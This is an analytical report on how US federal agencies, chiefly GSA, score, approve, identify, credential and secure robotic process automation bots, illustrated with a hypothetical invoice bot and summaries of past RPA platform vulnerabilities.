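GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021; version 1.3 issued April 2025) scores what it calls a digital worker on six factors. GSA wrote it with a subcommittee of the federal government's chief information security officers. A reviewer chooses the highest-scoring option that applies for each factor and adds up the points. A total of up to 35 is Low, 36 to 55 is Moderate, 56 to 90 is High, and anything above 90 is Critical.

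The table applies the matrix to three versions of the invoice bot. The basic version reads ordinary business data, stays on the internal network and follows its script. The second handles personal data instead. The third also acts on its own "insights" (conclusions it draws from the data) without human review.

| Factor | Options and points | Basic bot | With personal data | Also acting without review |
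|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Attended 0, unattended 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data | Public 0, operational 5, personal or health 55, critical or very high volumes of operational 90 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Network | None 0, internal or external 5, both 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of output | Internal business 5, outside organizations or public reporting 25, mission-critical work, health or safety 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
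| Account | None 0, standard 10, one administrator account 35, several 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acting on its own insights | Never 0, after human review 5, without review 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 35, Low | 85, High | 95, Critical |

The playbook is guidance. GSA states that it is neither official policy nor mandated action, and agencies may adjust the levels.

It is also debatable whether the playbook covers plain scripted bots. GSA defines a digital worker as software that performs a business task much as a human user would and uses AI or other autonomous decision-making. Its list of common types includes chatbots and machine learning but not RPA. But the playbook's distinction between attended and unattended operation is familiar from RPA, and one of its worked examples, software that copies COVID-19 data from state websites onto a map, sounds like an ordinary bot. Federal News Network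 reported that GSA was launching a handbook, apparently the playbook's forerunner, to help agencies run RPA bots around the clock instead of only while employees supervised them. An agency can reasonably use the matrix for scripted bots, though the last factor will nearly always be zero.

### How much a score depends on judgment

The invoice bot's 35 is the highest possible Low score, so one less favorable answer moves it up a band. Some less favorable answers are easy to defend. Suppliers are outside organizations, which could raise the output score from 5 to 25 and the total to 55, the top of Moderate. A self-employed supplier's invoice may show a home address, which is personal data and brings the total to 85. A large agency might decide that its bot handles "very high volumes" of operational data, an answer to which GSA assigns 90 points without defining a threshold. That would bring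 the total to 120, which is Critical.

Two careful reviewers could put the same bot in different risk bands. Their written reasons are probably more useful than the total score, because a later reviewer can check whether the reasons still hold.

The matrix gives far more weight to a bot's data and output than to its independence. Data and output can each add 90 points, while acting without human review adds at most 10. In GSA's example, hospital software that reads patients' records and recommends a diagnosis scores 170. It would score 180 if it also treated patients without asking a doctor. ExecutiveGov, however, had described the earlier handbook as setting procedures according to a bot's level of supervision.

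These weights are defensible because GSA defines the impact level as the potential magnitude of harm, and a bot that can read only public websites can't leak a personnel file, however independent it is. But the likelihood of harm matters too. If software that chose its own actions replaced the invoice bot, with the same data and account, it would score 45, or Moderate, while a script that only copied home addresses between two internal systems would score 85. An organization that worries about unpredictable behavior would have to give the last factor more weight or test for such behavior separately.

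The matrix also barely reflects what a bot does to records. A standard account scores 10 points whether it can only read records or can also change and delete them. No factor covers how many entries the bot makes in a night or how easily somebody could reverse them. The COVID-19 map and the invoice bot both score 35, but an error in the invoices could cost money.

GSA doesn't require agencies to give digital workers scored Low their own identities. The playbook requires a documented business need and an accountable sponsor only for those scored Moderate or higher. This is reasonable for the map, but it would be a mistake for a bot that creates debts overnight, because the agency might not be able to trace an odd entry to the bot or to anyone responsible for it. An agency that wants every digital worker to have an identity can follow the Moderate process for those scored Low.

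### How GSA approves a bot

GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023) sets out the steps a bot must complete to get an "approval to use" before it can run in production. This is a lighter decision than the "authorization to operate" that GSA requires for whole systems. GSA's *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) defines an authorization as a management decision to accept the risk of operating a system, and an approval as permission to use a service or feature on an already authorized system. GSA can therefore authorize the RPA platform and then approve bots one by one. When the platform's authorization expires, the approvals of all its bots expire too.

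If the invoice bot belonged to GSA, its development would begin with a process design document that describes the work step by step, with screenshots and diagrams of where the data goes. The process owner must approve this document. The developer then prepares the bot in a test environment and requests access to any websites it needs.

Next, the project team records a video of the bot at work, narrating each action, and extracts the workflow from the software. GSA sends both to its privacy office and to the RPA program's information systems security officer, who coordinates the approval. The video is useful because an official who can't read the script can still see the bot open a supplier's bank details and ask why. GSA allows the process owner's staff to test whether the bot does the job while the security review is under way.

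Formally, every approval starts with a privacy threshold assessment, a short check for personal information. The privacy office may then ask for a full privacy impact assessment, which GSA publishes. The full assessment covers the system that holds the information rather than the bot, so for the invoice bot it would cover the accounting system.

The team must also answer a set of risk questions in an attributes questionnaire. GSA classes the bot as simple if every answer is "No" and as complex if any answer is "Yes". Unlike the points system, this method doesn't require weighing an administrator account against personal data, but it provides only two levels of scrutiny. GSA keeps the questionnaire on its internal website, so outsiders can't easily judge how risky a bot must be to count as complex.

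### The simple and complex routes

For a simple bot, the team sends all these documents to the RPA security officer, who adds the bot to an inventory, reviews the package and can approve it alone.

A complex bot needs more signatures. The owner, security officer and security manager of every system it will use must agree. The RPA security officer then reviews the package and, if the bot has its own account, uses the video and workflow to correct the account's permissions. The RPA program's information systems security manager makes the final decision. GSA doesn't let one person be both security officer and security manager for the same system, so at least two people in the RPA program examine each complex bot.

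In 2020, GSA stopped requiring system owners to approve simple bots. This saves paperwork, but the owner of an accounting system who doesn't know about a bot can't warn the people running it before the screens change. The documents for a simple bot still include a system access form, so some owners may find out that way.

GSA is much stricter about AI in this procedure than in the playbook. It allows bots to use AI or machine learning only by exception, with approval from both the RPA security manager and the agency's chief information security officer. In the playbook's matrix, acting on AI-generated insights adds at most 10 points.

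For an unattended bot with its own account, the developer also records normal behavior where practical, including how long the bot is expected to run, how often it runs and how many files it usually reads and writes. These figures are useful only if somebody compares them with the bot's actual behavior, but the same 2023 revision removed several of GSA's monitoring rules.

That revision, the third, appears to be the latest. GSA described the same simple and complex routes in August 2026. In 2024, the GSA Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency reassess the whole guide, and the office lists that recommendation as open.

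### Changing a bot after approval

Reviewers approve the script they have seen. Change control is the set of rules that stops a different script from replacing it unnoticed.

Suppose the invoice bot sets aside any invoice above $5,000 for a person to check, and the finance department wants to raise the limit to $50,000. The developer should save the new script as a separate version so the team can go back to the old one if needed. The team then tests the new version on past invoices for which the team knows the correct entries, including some just below and just above the new limit. The process owner checks the results.

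Someone other than the developer should then move the new version into production. Otherwise a developer could remove the limit for one night and restore it in the morning. The orchestrator should record which version each run used so that, if the new script is faulty, the accounts office can find the invoices it handled without checking a whole month's entries.

GSA requires a new security review when a change affects a bot's "approved security posture", and the team must list every change it has made. The design document and related papers need new approval before the bot can connect to another system. Raising a bot's invoice limit tenfold might trigger neither rule, because the bot would keep the same account, data and systems, but it could then enter much larger invoices without anybody checking them first. Security rules can miss the changes that matter most to the finance director,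 so changes to business rules should also go back to the process owner.

GSA uses a more detailed test for changes to whole systems, which an organization could adapt for bots. GSA asks whether a change:

- adds or connects something outside the boundary that officials authorized
- introduces new types of data or raises the possible impact
- alters how users sign in or what they may do
- weakens or bypasses a security control
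- requires somebody to accept new or greater risk

A single "Yes" answer pauses the release while security staff assess the change. Staff must record their decision and reasons even when every answer is "No". A strict reviewer might decide that the higher invoice limit increases risk, while a hurried one might call it a routine business decision. The written reason at least lets an auditor see which view prevailed.

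### Changes in the applications a bot uses

A bot can also start making mistakes when nobody has touched its script. If an update to the accounting system swaps two fields on the invoice screen, the bot may type the tax where the total belongs. Its version number stays the same, so a team that watches only the script will see nothing unusual. (A language-model agent can have a similar problem when a vendor updates the model behind it.)

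GSA's bot guide has no explicit rule for an application update that moves a field. The five questions might not catch the change either, because it needn't affect data, access or security controls. The safeguard is the system owner's warning before an update, which gives the center of excellence time to run the affected bots' test cases on the updated application before staff start using it.

Outside websites are harder to manage, since their owners may change them without warning. The Turkish municipality had this problem with ministry websites. A developer can reduce the risk by making the bot check that the expected label is next to a field before it reads or types anything. If the label has moved, the bot should stop.

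Not every change needs a full approval. The following division would be reasonable for the invoice bot:

| Change | What to repeat before the bot runs again |
|---|---|
| The script's wording or layout, with no effect on results | Tests |
| A business rule, such as the invoice limit | Tests and the process owner's approval |
| New data, especially personal data | Privacy assessment, risk score and security review |
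| A new system or website | The system owner's approval and the security review |
| Wider permissions for the bot's account | Security review, with the system owner's agreement |
| New screens or fields in an application the bot uses | Tests on the updated application |
| An update to the RPA platform | Tests of the most important bots |

Reviewers also have to be quick, because staff who expect a delay like the five weeks of repeated tests at Kämäräinen's company have a reason to call every change minor.

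These rules are hardest to follow when a repair is urgent. If the invoice bot breaks at month-end, the accounts office won't want to wait for a committee. If a tested repair only restores what the bot did before, the platform administrator could release it at once and have the usual approvers review it the next working day. A change that goes further, such as a higher invoice limit, can wait for approval.

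## Accounts and identities for bots

An approved bot still needs an account to sign in. It can use the account of the person it works for, a service account shared by several programs, or its own account. The choice determines whose name appears in the accounting system's log and how hard it is to find the person responsible for a wrong entry.

### Borrowed, shared and individual accounts

For the invoice bot, the options compare as follows:

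| Account | What the accounting system's log shows | Who can answer for an entry |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | The clerk's name, on her entries and the bot's | The clerk, even for entries she never saw |
| A shared service account | One name for every program that uses the account | Nobody, until someone works out which program made the entry |
| The bot's own | The bot's ID | The official named in the bot's identity record |

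Letting a bot borrow a person's account works reasonably well when the bot is attended. Under GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), an attended bot uses the account of its "bot custodian", the person who runs it and signs rules of behavior for it. The log can't show whether the custodian or the bot typed something, but the custodian was present either way.

If an unattended invoice bot signs in with a clerk's credentials, the log records its entries as hers, and either could be blamed for the other's mistakes. The bot also gets all the clerk's access, which is more than its task requires. Even so, GSA's *RPA Playbook*, produced by a network of federal RPA staff, reports that many agencies ran their pilots on employees' credentials because this met the existing rules with little cost or delay. It advises them to plan a more robust approach soon after launch.

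Shared service accounts are often a workaround too. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* explains that some agencies use them because the team setting up a bot can't get, or isn't allowed to get, an individual user account for software. In the GSA blog post *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?*, Medved and Myers warn that such accounts can carry excessive privileges. An account shared by programs with different tasks needs every permission that any of them uses.

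Under GSA's guide, unattended bots get non-person entity accounts, which are directory accounts assigned to bots instead of people. The *Robotic Process Automation Request Form* (2026) from OPM, the federal personnel agency, calls the account a "service account" but requires a separate one for each unattended bot. Because agencies use different names, an auditor should ask how many programs use an account.

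### The rule in memorandum M-19-17

The main federal rule on bot identities is a short passage in Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019). It requires agencies to manage the identities of devices, non-person entities and automated technologies, including RPA tools and AI, so that each identity is "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed across the agency."

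The memorandum doesn't define these words, but their practical meaning is fairly clear. An identity is distinguishable if someone reading a log can tell the bot from an employee and from other software. It is auditable if a reviewer can trace an action to that identity and then to whoever is responsible for it. Consistent management means the finance and personnel offices follow the same rules for their bots. Agencies must also be able to bind credentials to a bot and to update, revoke and destroy them.

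The memorandum is less clear about whether each bot needs an identity or only the platform that runs them all, since "RPA tools" could mean either. Elsewhere, Vought defines an identity as the "unique representation of a subject", which favors one per bot, but the memorandum never forbids bots from sharing an account.

According to the *RPA Playbook*, the federal CIO community had issued no authoritative guidance on credentials for non-person entities, so each agency had to write its own policy. GSA's identity playbook later filled part of that gap with nonbinding advice. The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) listed it among the existing policies that agencies should follow.

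### A bot with an employee's identity

Two years before the memorandum, GCN's *NASA’s newest employee isn’t human* (2017) described Washington, a bot at the NASA Shared Services Center with its own computer, email account, application permissions and role. A manager there called it a "digital employee". Its first job was to copy information from emails into personnel files as part of suitability checks on job candidates.

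The bot's full name was George Washington, and the center named later bots after NASA missions, according to *George Washington’s connection to Shared Services Organizations*, an SSON column by a manager at the center. The *RPA Playbook* recommends names that no one could mistake for a person's and that relate to the bot's task. Mission names meet the first condition but don't relate to the bot's task.

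GovLoop's *First to Automation, NASA Takes RPA Agencywide* reports eight bots across 40 processes at the center. If each bot had one account, as the Washington bot seems to have had, each account covered five processes on average. An auditor who found an account name in a log would know which bot had acted, but not which process it was running.

### Processes designed for people

Employee account forms have fields for things a bot doesn't have, such as a surname or a workstation location. They also tend to lack fields for information a bot's record needs, such as its custodian's name. Ken Myers of GSA told Federal News Network that many agencies had issued credentials to bots through processes designed for people, and that these processes didn't always work.

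Agencies have found ways to complete the forms for bots. GSA's identity playbook suggests entering the bot's function as its first name and "DW", for digital worker, plus a number as its last name, as in Diagnosis DW01 for a hospital program. The *RPA Playbook* suggests listing the sponsor or custodian as the bot's supervisor and reserving a range of mock numbers for systems that require a Social Security number. These entries may allow the form to be completed, but anyone who later uses the database to count employees must know to exclude the bot.

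Multi-factor login is a harder problem because nobody is present to insert a smart card or approve a message on a phone after an unattended bot enters its password. Deloitte's *Strategies for digital labor identity management* warns that the login functions built into RPA software generally replay usernames and passwords, which may be too weak for sensitive federal applications.

M-19-17 makes the government's standard identity card, known as PIV, the main login method for federal employees. It describes the PIV credential as resulting from the vetting of a human holder. OPM nevertheless expects agencies to give their bots smart-card credentials, or to explain what prevents this and request an exception. OPM may mean digital certificates, which the *RPA Playbook* says agencies can issue to bots through the same system that supports employees' cards.

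GSA's identity playbook calls for multi-factor login for bots scored Moderate or higher. At the Moderate level, it permits biometric factors such as fingerprints, which bots don't have, so this option looks like a leftover from the rules for people. In practice, one of a bot's factors will usually be a cryptographic key that its machine can use without human help, so the login is only as secure as that machine and the key's storage.

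Background checks don't transfer well to bots either. A new script has no past conduct to investigate, so GSA can offer only reviews of its code, ethics and possible bias. The people who write and look after the script can be investigated, but GSA's playbook doesn't cover checks on sponsors and custodians, so an agency has to make sure that its ordinary personnel rules cover them and the developers.

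### Sponsors and custodians

Under GSA's identity playbook, a sponsor is accountable for a bot's compliance and must be a federal employee. The sponsor appoints a custodian and a backup, answers questions about the bot and oversees who has access to it. The custodian, who may be a contractor, looks after the bot day to day, maintains its access, changes its passwords and monitors the data going in and out.

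For the invoice bot, the sponsor could be the head of accounts payable and the custodian an analyst in the center of excellence. For a bot scored Critical, GSA suggests a sponsor at the level of chief information officer or chief information security officer. In GSA's own hospital example, however, the chief information security officer delegates the role to the system's security manager. A security manager will probably know more about the bot's access but may find it harder to make a hospital department stop using the bot.

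GSA also says a custodian should have access comparable to the bot's. This makes it harder for someone with few rights to use a bot to get around those limits. The drawback is that a custodian may get access to the accounting system only because of the bot, and somebody has to remember to revoke that access when the job ends.

GSA's 2023 guide uses "custodian" more narrowly, to mean the person who runs an attended bot. Under that guide, an unattended bot has a process owner on the business side and a platform administrator on the technical side, but no one with the title of custodian.

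### The identity record

The identity record connects the name in the log to the people responsible. GSA recommends keeping one for every bot that has its own identity, whatever its risk level. For the invoice bot, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Digital worker | True |
| User ID | AccountsPayable.DW01 |
| First and last name | AccountsPayable, DW01 |
| Sponsor | The head of accounts payable, by name |
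| Custodian | An analyst in the center of excellence, by name |
| Description (optional) | Enters supplier invoices |
| Responsible organization (optional) | Finance department |
| Impact level | Moderate |
| Acknowledgments | When the sponsor and custodian last accepted responsibility, and when each must do so again |
| Reviews | Dates of the code, ethics and bias reviews |
| Approved network addresses | Needed only for High and Critical |

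The bot may operate only from its approved network addresses. If a thief uses its password from an outside computer, the unfamiliar address should reveal the theft. This works only if the approved range is narrow. In GSA's hospital example, the approved range is a block of 65,536 internal addresses, which could include every computer in the building.

The record has no field for which systems a bot may enter or what it may do there. The description is optional, and GSA's hospital example leaves it out. An auditor with only this record could find the right person to ask, but would need the bot's inventory entry or design document to judge whether its access was reasonable.

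### Recertification and removal

GSA's identity playbook recommends that sponsors and custodians accept their responsibility again every year for bots scored Moderate or High, and every six months for Critical bots. It sets no interval for Low bots, which may have no identity to recertify. OPM requires yearly recertification of every bot that uses USA Staffing, its hiring system for federal agencies, and may demand more frequent checks for bots it considers a critical risk.

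A signature shows that someone still accepts responsibility, but not that the bot still needs its access. GSA also recommends periodic access reviews. It would be sensible to do the review and the signing together, so that the sponsor has the list of permissions at hand. A yearly cycle can also leave a bot without a sponsor for months if the sponsor resigns just after signing. An organization can avoid this by adding bots to the checklist it uses when employees leave.

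When a bot is no longer needed, GSA's steps are to:

- back up its important data and settings, and archive its logs and access records
- remove its access to every system and network, and disable its accounts
- mark its identity record as inactive
- tell the sponsor, custodian and IT staff, and document the removal

The playbook gives no deadline for any of this and doesn't cover removing the access that custodians and developers had because of the bot. GSA's own program was late in removing such access, according to GSA's inspector general.

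### Whether bots should share an account

GSA's 2023 guide lets several automations share one non-person entity account if they need the same permissions. An automation that needs elevated permissions (more than a standard user has) must have a separate account. OPM requires each unattended bot in USA Staffing to have its own account, with a marker in the profile that identifies it as a bot. Each unattended bot must also have its own government email address, with no exceptions. GSA's identity playbook rules out shared service-account credentials, which puts it closer to OPM's position than to GSA's own guide.

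Sharing an account saves work because ten bots then need one password and one identity record instead of ten of each. The *RPA Playbook* describes a tension between giving each software license as little access as possible and keeping it in use around the clock. A license tied to one account with narrow access may sit idle for most of the night, but it can stay in use if the account suits ten bots.

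Shared accounts make errors harder to trace. Suppose the invoice bot shares an account with a bot that enters suppliers' credit notes, and a wrong entry appears at 2:14 a.m. The accounting system shows only the shared name. If the orchestrator's records show that only one of the bots was running, an investigator can attribute the entry to it. If both were running, the investigator has to compare machines, timings and the entries themselves.

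Shared accounts also become harder to control over time. Two bots may need identical permissions when they are new, but if one later has to edit supplier addresses, a hurried administrator may add that right to the shared account, giving it to both bots. If someone steals the password, closing the account stops both bots. When the organization retires one bot, the account has to stay open for the other.

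GSA's condition that bots sharing an account must have matching permissions prevents most of the excess access, at least at first, but it doesn't help trace an action to a particular bot. Its exception for elevated access also doesn't cover bots like the invoice bot, which can create debts all night with a standard user's rights. A better rule would be to give a bot its own account if it changes records that somebody may later have to trace. The invoice bot should therefore have its own account, but bots that only read the same public data could share one with little harm.

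### Bots in a system's security plan

Federal agencies keep a security plan for each information system that describes its connections and data flows and how each security control works. If the plan for an accounting system omits an invoice bot, security assessors may never examine the account the bot uses to change the system's records every night.

The GSA Office of Inspector General reproduced GSA's instructions for covering bots in these plans, taken from the 2020 version of the bot guide. They follow the government's standard catalog of security controls. For the invoice bot, the main entries would cover:

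- **Account management (AC-2):** how the bot's account is handled differently from an employee's, for instance that a sponsor recertifies it every year.
- **Least privilege (AC-6):** how the bot's rights differ from those of the custodian who runs it.
- **Identification and authentication (IA-2):** whether the bot signs in as itself or as its custodian, and how multi-factor login works if it has privileged access.
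- **Authenticator management (IA-5):** how its passwords or keys are managed, and when they change.
- **Rules of behavior (PL-4):** a link to the rules its custodian must follow.

The least-privilege instruction suits an attended bot better than the invoice bot, which runs at night with no one operating it. The invoice bot's plan should list what its account may do, such as create invoice entries, and what it may not do, such as release payments.

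GSA's policy also required each plan to list every bot that used the system. The inspector general's auditors checked the plans for 16 systems and found that none fully met the policy. Seven didn't mention bots at all, and ten failed to list and authorize the bots' non-person entity accounts. The auditors chose the sample by judgment, so the figures can't be projected to all of GSA's systems, but only 21 systems interacted with bots.

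This was difficult partly because the people who knew about the bots didn't write the plans. RPA managers argued that they had no authority to update another system's plan, while system staff might not know which bots were signing in. NASA's bot program tried to address this. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NASA considers security plan for growing fleet of unattended bots* describes work on an agency-wide plan that would show system administrators how NASA had vetted each unattended bot. NASA had six such bots in production at the time.

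At first, GSA responded to the audit by changing its requirement to "suggested actions". The security manager for its RPA systems said system staff should decide whether an update was necessary. After the auditors objected, GSA said it would make the updates mandatory again.

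## Storing and releasing bot passwords

Even if the invoice bot has its own account, nobody is there to type its password when it runs overnight. Some system has to store the password in a form that software can use, and whoever controls that system may be able to use the password too.

The bot needs one password for Windows and another for the accounting system. UiPath's *Windows sessions* describes how the Robot Service, a program on the bot's machine, opens a Windows session for the bot's user and starts the script inside it. The script then signs in to the accounting system.

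### Places to keep a password

| Place | Who can read the password | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The script | Anyone who can open the script or an old copy of it | A developer edits the script and the team releases a new version |
| The Windows credential store on the machine | Any program running as the same Windows user | Someone signed in as that user updates it on each machine |
| The orchestrator's database | The orchestrator, and the bots it gives the password to | An administrator enters the new password in the orchestrator |
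| An external vault | Administrators and programs with permission to retrieve it | The vault changes it on a schedule, or an administrator does |

The script is the worst of these places to store a password. The password is copied along with the script, including to test machines and backups. Changing the password means releasing the bot again, so a busy team may not change it for years. ServiceNow's *CyberArk credential storage integration* presents the vault product CyberArk as a way to remove passwords from scripts and configuration files, so that a company can log password use and change passwords regularly.

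GSA's attended bots use the Windows credential store, which holds the custodian's passwords. Windows encrypts the passwords on the hard drive and prevents other users from reading them. But GSA warns in its guide that any program running under a user's account can read that user's store. If the custodian opens a malicious attachment in the same session, the attachment could collect every password the bot uses. GSA runs attended bots on virtual desktops and bans bots from employees' own workstations, which should keep the bots away from some of what employees download.

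The orchestrator's database is an easy place to store bot passwords. According to UiPath's *Credential Stores*, it is the default for new customers and comes with every license, whereas access to external vaults depends on the license. Another RPA vendor, Automation Anywhere, describes a similar arrangement in *Credential storage* and encrypts passwords before sending them to the database. A thief who copies only the database therefore gets little of use, but the orchestrator must be able to decrypt the passwords, so an intruder who takes it over can probably obtain them.

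An external vault lets one team manage passwords while another schedules bots. UiPath's *Integrating credential stores* describes two ways to connect some vaults to Orchestrator. With a read-only connection, the vault's administrator creates each password and Orchestrator can only fetch it. With a read-write connection, Orchestrator can also create passwords. The read-only option takes more work but keeps password management separate from bot scheduling.

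A carelessly configured vault can still expose passwords. Every folder in Orchestrator can use every credential store unless an administrator restricts access. UiPath's *Managing Credential Stores* also warns that two tenants, which are separate areas within one Orchestrator installation, can reach each other's passwords if they connect to CyberArk with the same settings.

### A vault retrieval, step by step

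GSA keeps its unattended bots' passwords in CyberArk. (Palo Alto Networks has since bought CyberArk and renamed it Idira, but UiPath's software still uses the old name.) UiPath's *Storing Robot Credentials in CyberArk* and its related instructions describe the setup for customers who run Orchestrator on their own servers. For the invoice bot's Windows password, it would work like this:

1. A vault administrator registers Orchestrator in CyberArk as an application and lists the machines from which it may request passwords.
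2. The administrator creates a "safe", a container with its own access list, and gives Orchestrator permission to retrieve accounts from it.
3. The administrator adds the bot's Windows account and password to the safe.
4. A platform administrator sets up the bot in Orchestrator with its username and the name of the CyberArk entry, but no password.
5. The nightly job starts, and Orchestrator asks CyberArk for the bot's password.
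6. CyberArk checks that the request comes from a permitted machine, finds the matching account and releases the password.
7. The Robot Service opens a Windows session for the bot's user and starts the script.
8. Later, CyberArk replaces the password on the account and in the safe.

After the first replacement, even the administrator who typed in the original password no longer knows the current one.

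The vault can also hold the password for the accounting system. The bot's script refers to the password by name and fetches it at the login screen. The bot then has the actual password, because it must type it into a field.

UiPath warns that a new password may take a few minutes to reach Orchestrator, because a CyberArk component keeps temporary copies of passwords. A job that starts in those minutes may try the old password, and repeated failures could lock the account. It is therefore safer to change passwords when no job is due.

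The vault must also be able to change the password on the account itself, because a new password stored in the vault won't work if Windows still has the old one. Under UiPath's instructions for another product, HashiCorp Vault, the vault has its own login to the company directory for this purpose. That login needs strong protection, because anyone who steals it may be able to reset the bots' passwords.

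### The credential that unlocks the vault

Orchestrator must prove its identity before a vault releases anything, and that often takes another password. For Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, it needs a "client secret", a password for software that expires on a set date. UiPath tells administrators to note the date and create a new secret beforehand. If they forget, every bot that relies on the vault could fail at once. Amazon's vault requires a pair of keys instead of a client secret. An organization that moves scattered bot passwords into a vault may therefore end up with one credential that gives access to all of them.

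This is still an improvement, because one credential is easier to guard than a hundred. CyberArk can also check the requesting machine's address, the operating-system user or a digital certificate. An address check relies on no secret that could be stolen, but an intruder who controls Orchestrator's server would pass it. A certificate makes it harder to impersonate the server from another machine, unless the intruder can copy the certificate's private key.

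The bot's machine must also prove its identity to Orchestrator. UiPath's *Unattended automations* recommends a client ID and secret, which the machine exchanges for a temporary token. An administrator can cut the machine off by deleting the secret. Orchestrator can also accept an older "machine key", but connections made with it don't expire, so a thief could use a stolen key for a long time.

At some point the organization has to trust a particular machine or piece of hardware. UiPath's *Login using nShield Key Storage Provider* describes unattended bots that log in to Windows with keys held in a device built to protect them, called a hardware security module. An intruder on the bot's machine might be able to use such a key but would find it much harder to extract it from the device.

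For some automations, the cloud provider can manage the credential. Microsoft tells customers who automate tasks with ordinary user accounts to switch to managed identities or service principals, which are identities meant for software. These suit programs that connect directly to a service, but are less useful for a bot that needs a user's desktop to type into an accounting screen.

### Authentication levels and password changes

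GSA ties the strength of a bot's login to the bot's score in the risk matrix. The identity playbook uses the word "shall" for these rules, although it is only guidance.

| Risk level | Login | Password changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One factor, such as a password, is enough | No interval given |
| Moderate | Multi-factor login, with a cryptographic key in hardware or software | Every 180 days |
| High and Critical | A phishing-resistant login, with a key that can't leave its hardware | Every 90 days |

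A login is phishing-resistant if a fake website can't capture and reuse it. GSA would replace cryptographic keys every year, certificates within three years and hardware tokens every five years. It would suspend any stolen credential within four hours.

GSA's rules for High and Critical bots are inconsistent because they exclude passwords but also specify how often to change them. The interval may be meant for older applications that accept only passwords, but the playbook doesn't explain it.

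A small difference in scoring can also be expensive. The basic invoice bot scores Low and has no deadline for changing its password, while the version that handles personal data scores High and needs hardware keys. Changing the Low bot's password would still be sensible, since a vault can do this with little extra work.

Regular password changes are practical at every level if the vault makes them. Without a vault, staff would have to make about 200 changes a year by hand for 50 bots on a 90-day schedule. GSA expects the custodian to change passwords with the sponsor's approval. With a vault, the sponsor could approve the schedule once instead of approving each change.

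The 90-day interval also gives only modest protection. Somebody who steals a password the day after a change can use it for almost three months. A nightly change would cut that to a day, but wouldn't stop a thief who can retrieve the new password from the vault.

Multi-factor login is harder for software that types into screens. UiPath's *Using EntraID users with multifactor authentication (MFA) for unattended robots* explains that a bot can't open a Windows session for a multi-factor account with only a password, but it can use smart-card credentials. UiPath's *Robot release notes* (2025) dates this option to November 2025 for accounts in Microsoft's Entra ID directory. A physical card must be in the machine at every login, but UiPath also supports virtual cards. Orchestrator's database or CyberArk may still have to store the credentials that go with the card.

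The accounting system may be a bigger obstacle, because its login screen might ask for a code from a phone. Vendors give conflicting advice about this:

- ServiceNow's *Create an MFA authenticator in RPA Hub* has the RPA platform generate the code. This gets the bot past the screen, but if the platform also holds the password, one break-in can expose both factors.
- Oracle's *Security for Robots* recommends a service account with multi-factor login turned off. This is simple, but leaves the password as the only barrier.
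- *How does Robot handle Multi-Factor Authentication?*, from UiPath's forum, suggests an attended bot that pauses while a person logs in. An accounts office that wants its invoices entered overnight can't use this.

None of these meets GSA's standard for High and Critical bots. A bot can type a code into a fake page as easily as into a real one, and the security keys that prevent this usually require a person to touch them. The best case is an accounting system that accepts the Windows login, so the bot never types a second password. If the system accepts only typed passwords, a bot that uses its screens can't meet the standard, so the organization has to replace the screen login with a direct connection, or accept the weaker login and restrict what the account can do.

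### What a vault does not prevent

A vault controls who receives a password, but not what they do with it. Someone who can edit the invoice bot can make it misuse its access or copy the password to a file, without opening the vault themselves. The vault's log would show a normal request from Orchestrator at the usual time.

A password vault cannot correct excessive permissions. If an invoice bot's account can release payments as well as enter invoices, frequent password changes do not narrow that access.

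Passwords and other sensitive data can also end up in files that nobody thinks to protect. UiPath's Robot Service takes screenshots while it opens a Windows session and saves them on the machine if the login fails. These probably reveal little, since Windows hides passwords as a user types them. Screenshots taken later, while the bot is working, could reveal more, for instance if the script types a password into the wrong field or opens a supplier's bank details.

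UiPath disclosed in its *Security Advisories & Bulletins* in December 2022 that someone with privileged access to Orchestrator's audit logs might be able to read the credentials Orchestrator used to connect to an outside vault. Those credentials could have given that person access to the passwords a customer kept there.

UiPath supplied a script to remove the exposed credentials and an update to stop Orchestrator from logging new ones. Customers who ran Orchestrator themselves needed both, because the script did not cover vaults they connected later. UiPath also advised customers, including cloud customers whose logs it had already cleaned, to change any password that might have been exposed.

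### Vulnerabilities in RPA platforms

An intruder who takes control of an orchestrator may not need to break into the vault, because the vault is set up to release passwords when the orchestrator requests them. Several official notices describe flaws that could have given people more access to an RPA platform than they should have had.

Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-17305* (2019), an early example for UiPath, reproduces an entry from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The details for Blue Prism come from *CVE-2022-36117* (2022) and *CVE-2022-36118* (2022), both published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and from NVD's *CVE-2022-36119*. Giuliani (2022) announced Blue Prism's fixes in *Security Vulnerability Notification*. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

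| Platform and notice | Possible consequence | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath Orchestrator, 2019 (Aqua Security) | Any logged-in user could change other accounts, including administrators', and run code | 8.8 | A version later than 2018.2.4 |
| UiPath Orchestrator, April 2022 (UiPath) | Someone with privileged access to one bot could obtain other bots' keys | 8.3 | Patches for all supported versions |
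| UiPath Orchestrator, March 2024 (UiPath) | A user with access to one work queue could export data from every queue in the tenant | 6.5 | Update |
| Blue Prism, 2022 (INCIBE) | A logged-in user could obtain stored credentials in encrypted form | 3.1 | Patches from version 6.4, or version 7.1 |
| Blue Prism, 2022 (INCIBE) | Any logged-in user could publish or retire processes | 5.3 | The same |
| Blue Prism, 2022 (NVD) | A logged-in user could run code with the server program's rights | Not given here | The same |

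An attacker needed some existing access to exploit any of these flaws, and the Blue Prism flaws that exposed credentials or allowed code to run also required a badly configured system. These conditions lower the risk, but a stolen employee login could still give an attacker enough access to start, which is a good reason to limit who can sign in to an orchestrator. UiPath's notices describe what an attacker could have done but don't report any actual attacks.

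The severity scores are a rough guide to urgency. The flaw that exposed vault credentials in UiPath's logs scored only 4.9, partly because an attacker needed privileged access to read the logs. A company whose vault holds the credentials for hundreds of accounts might still reasonably treat the flaw as an emergency.

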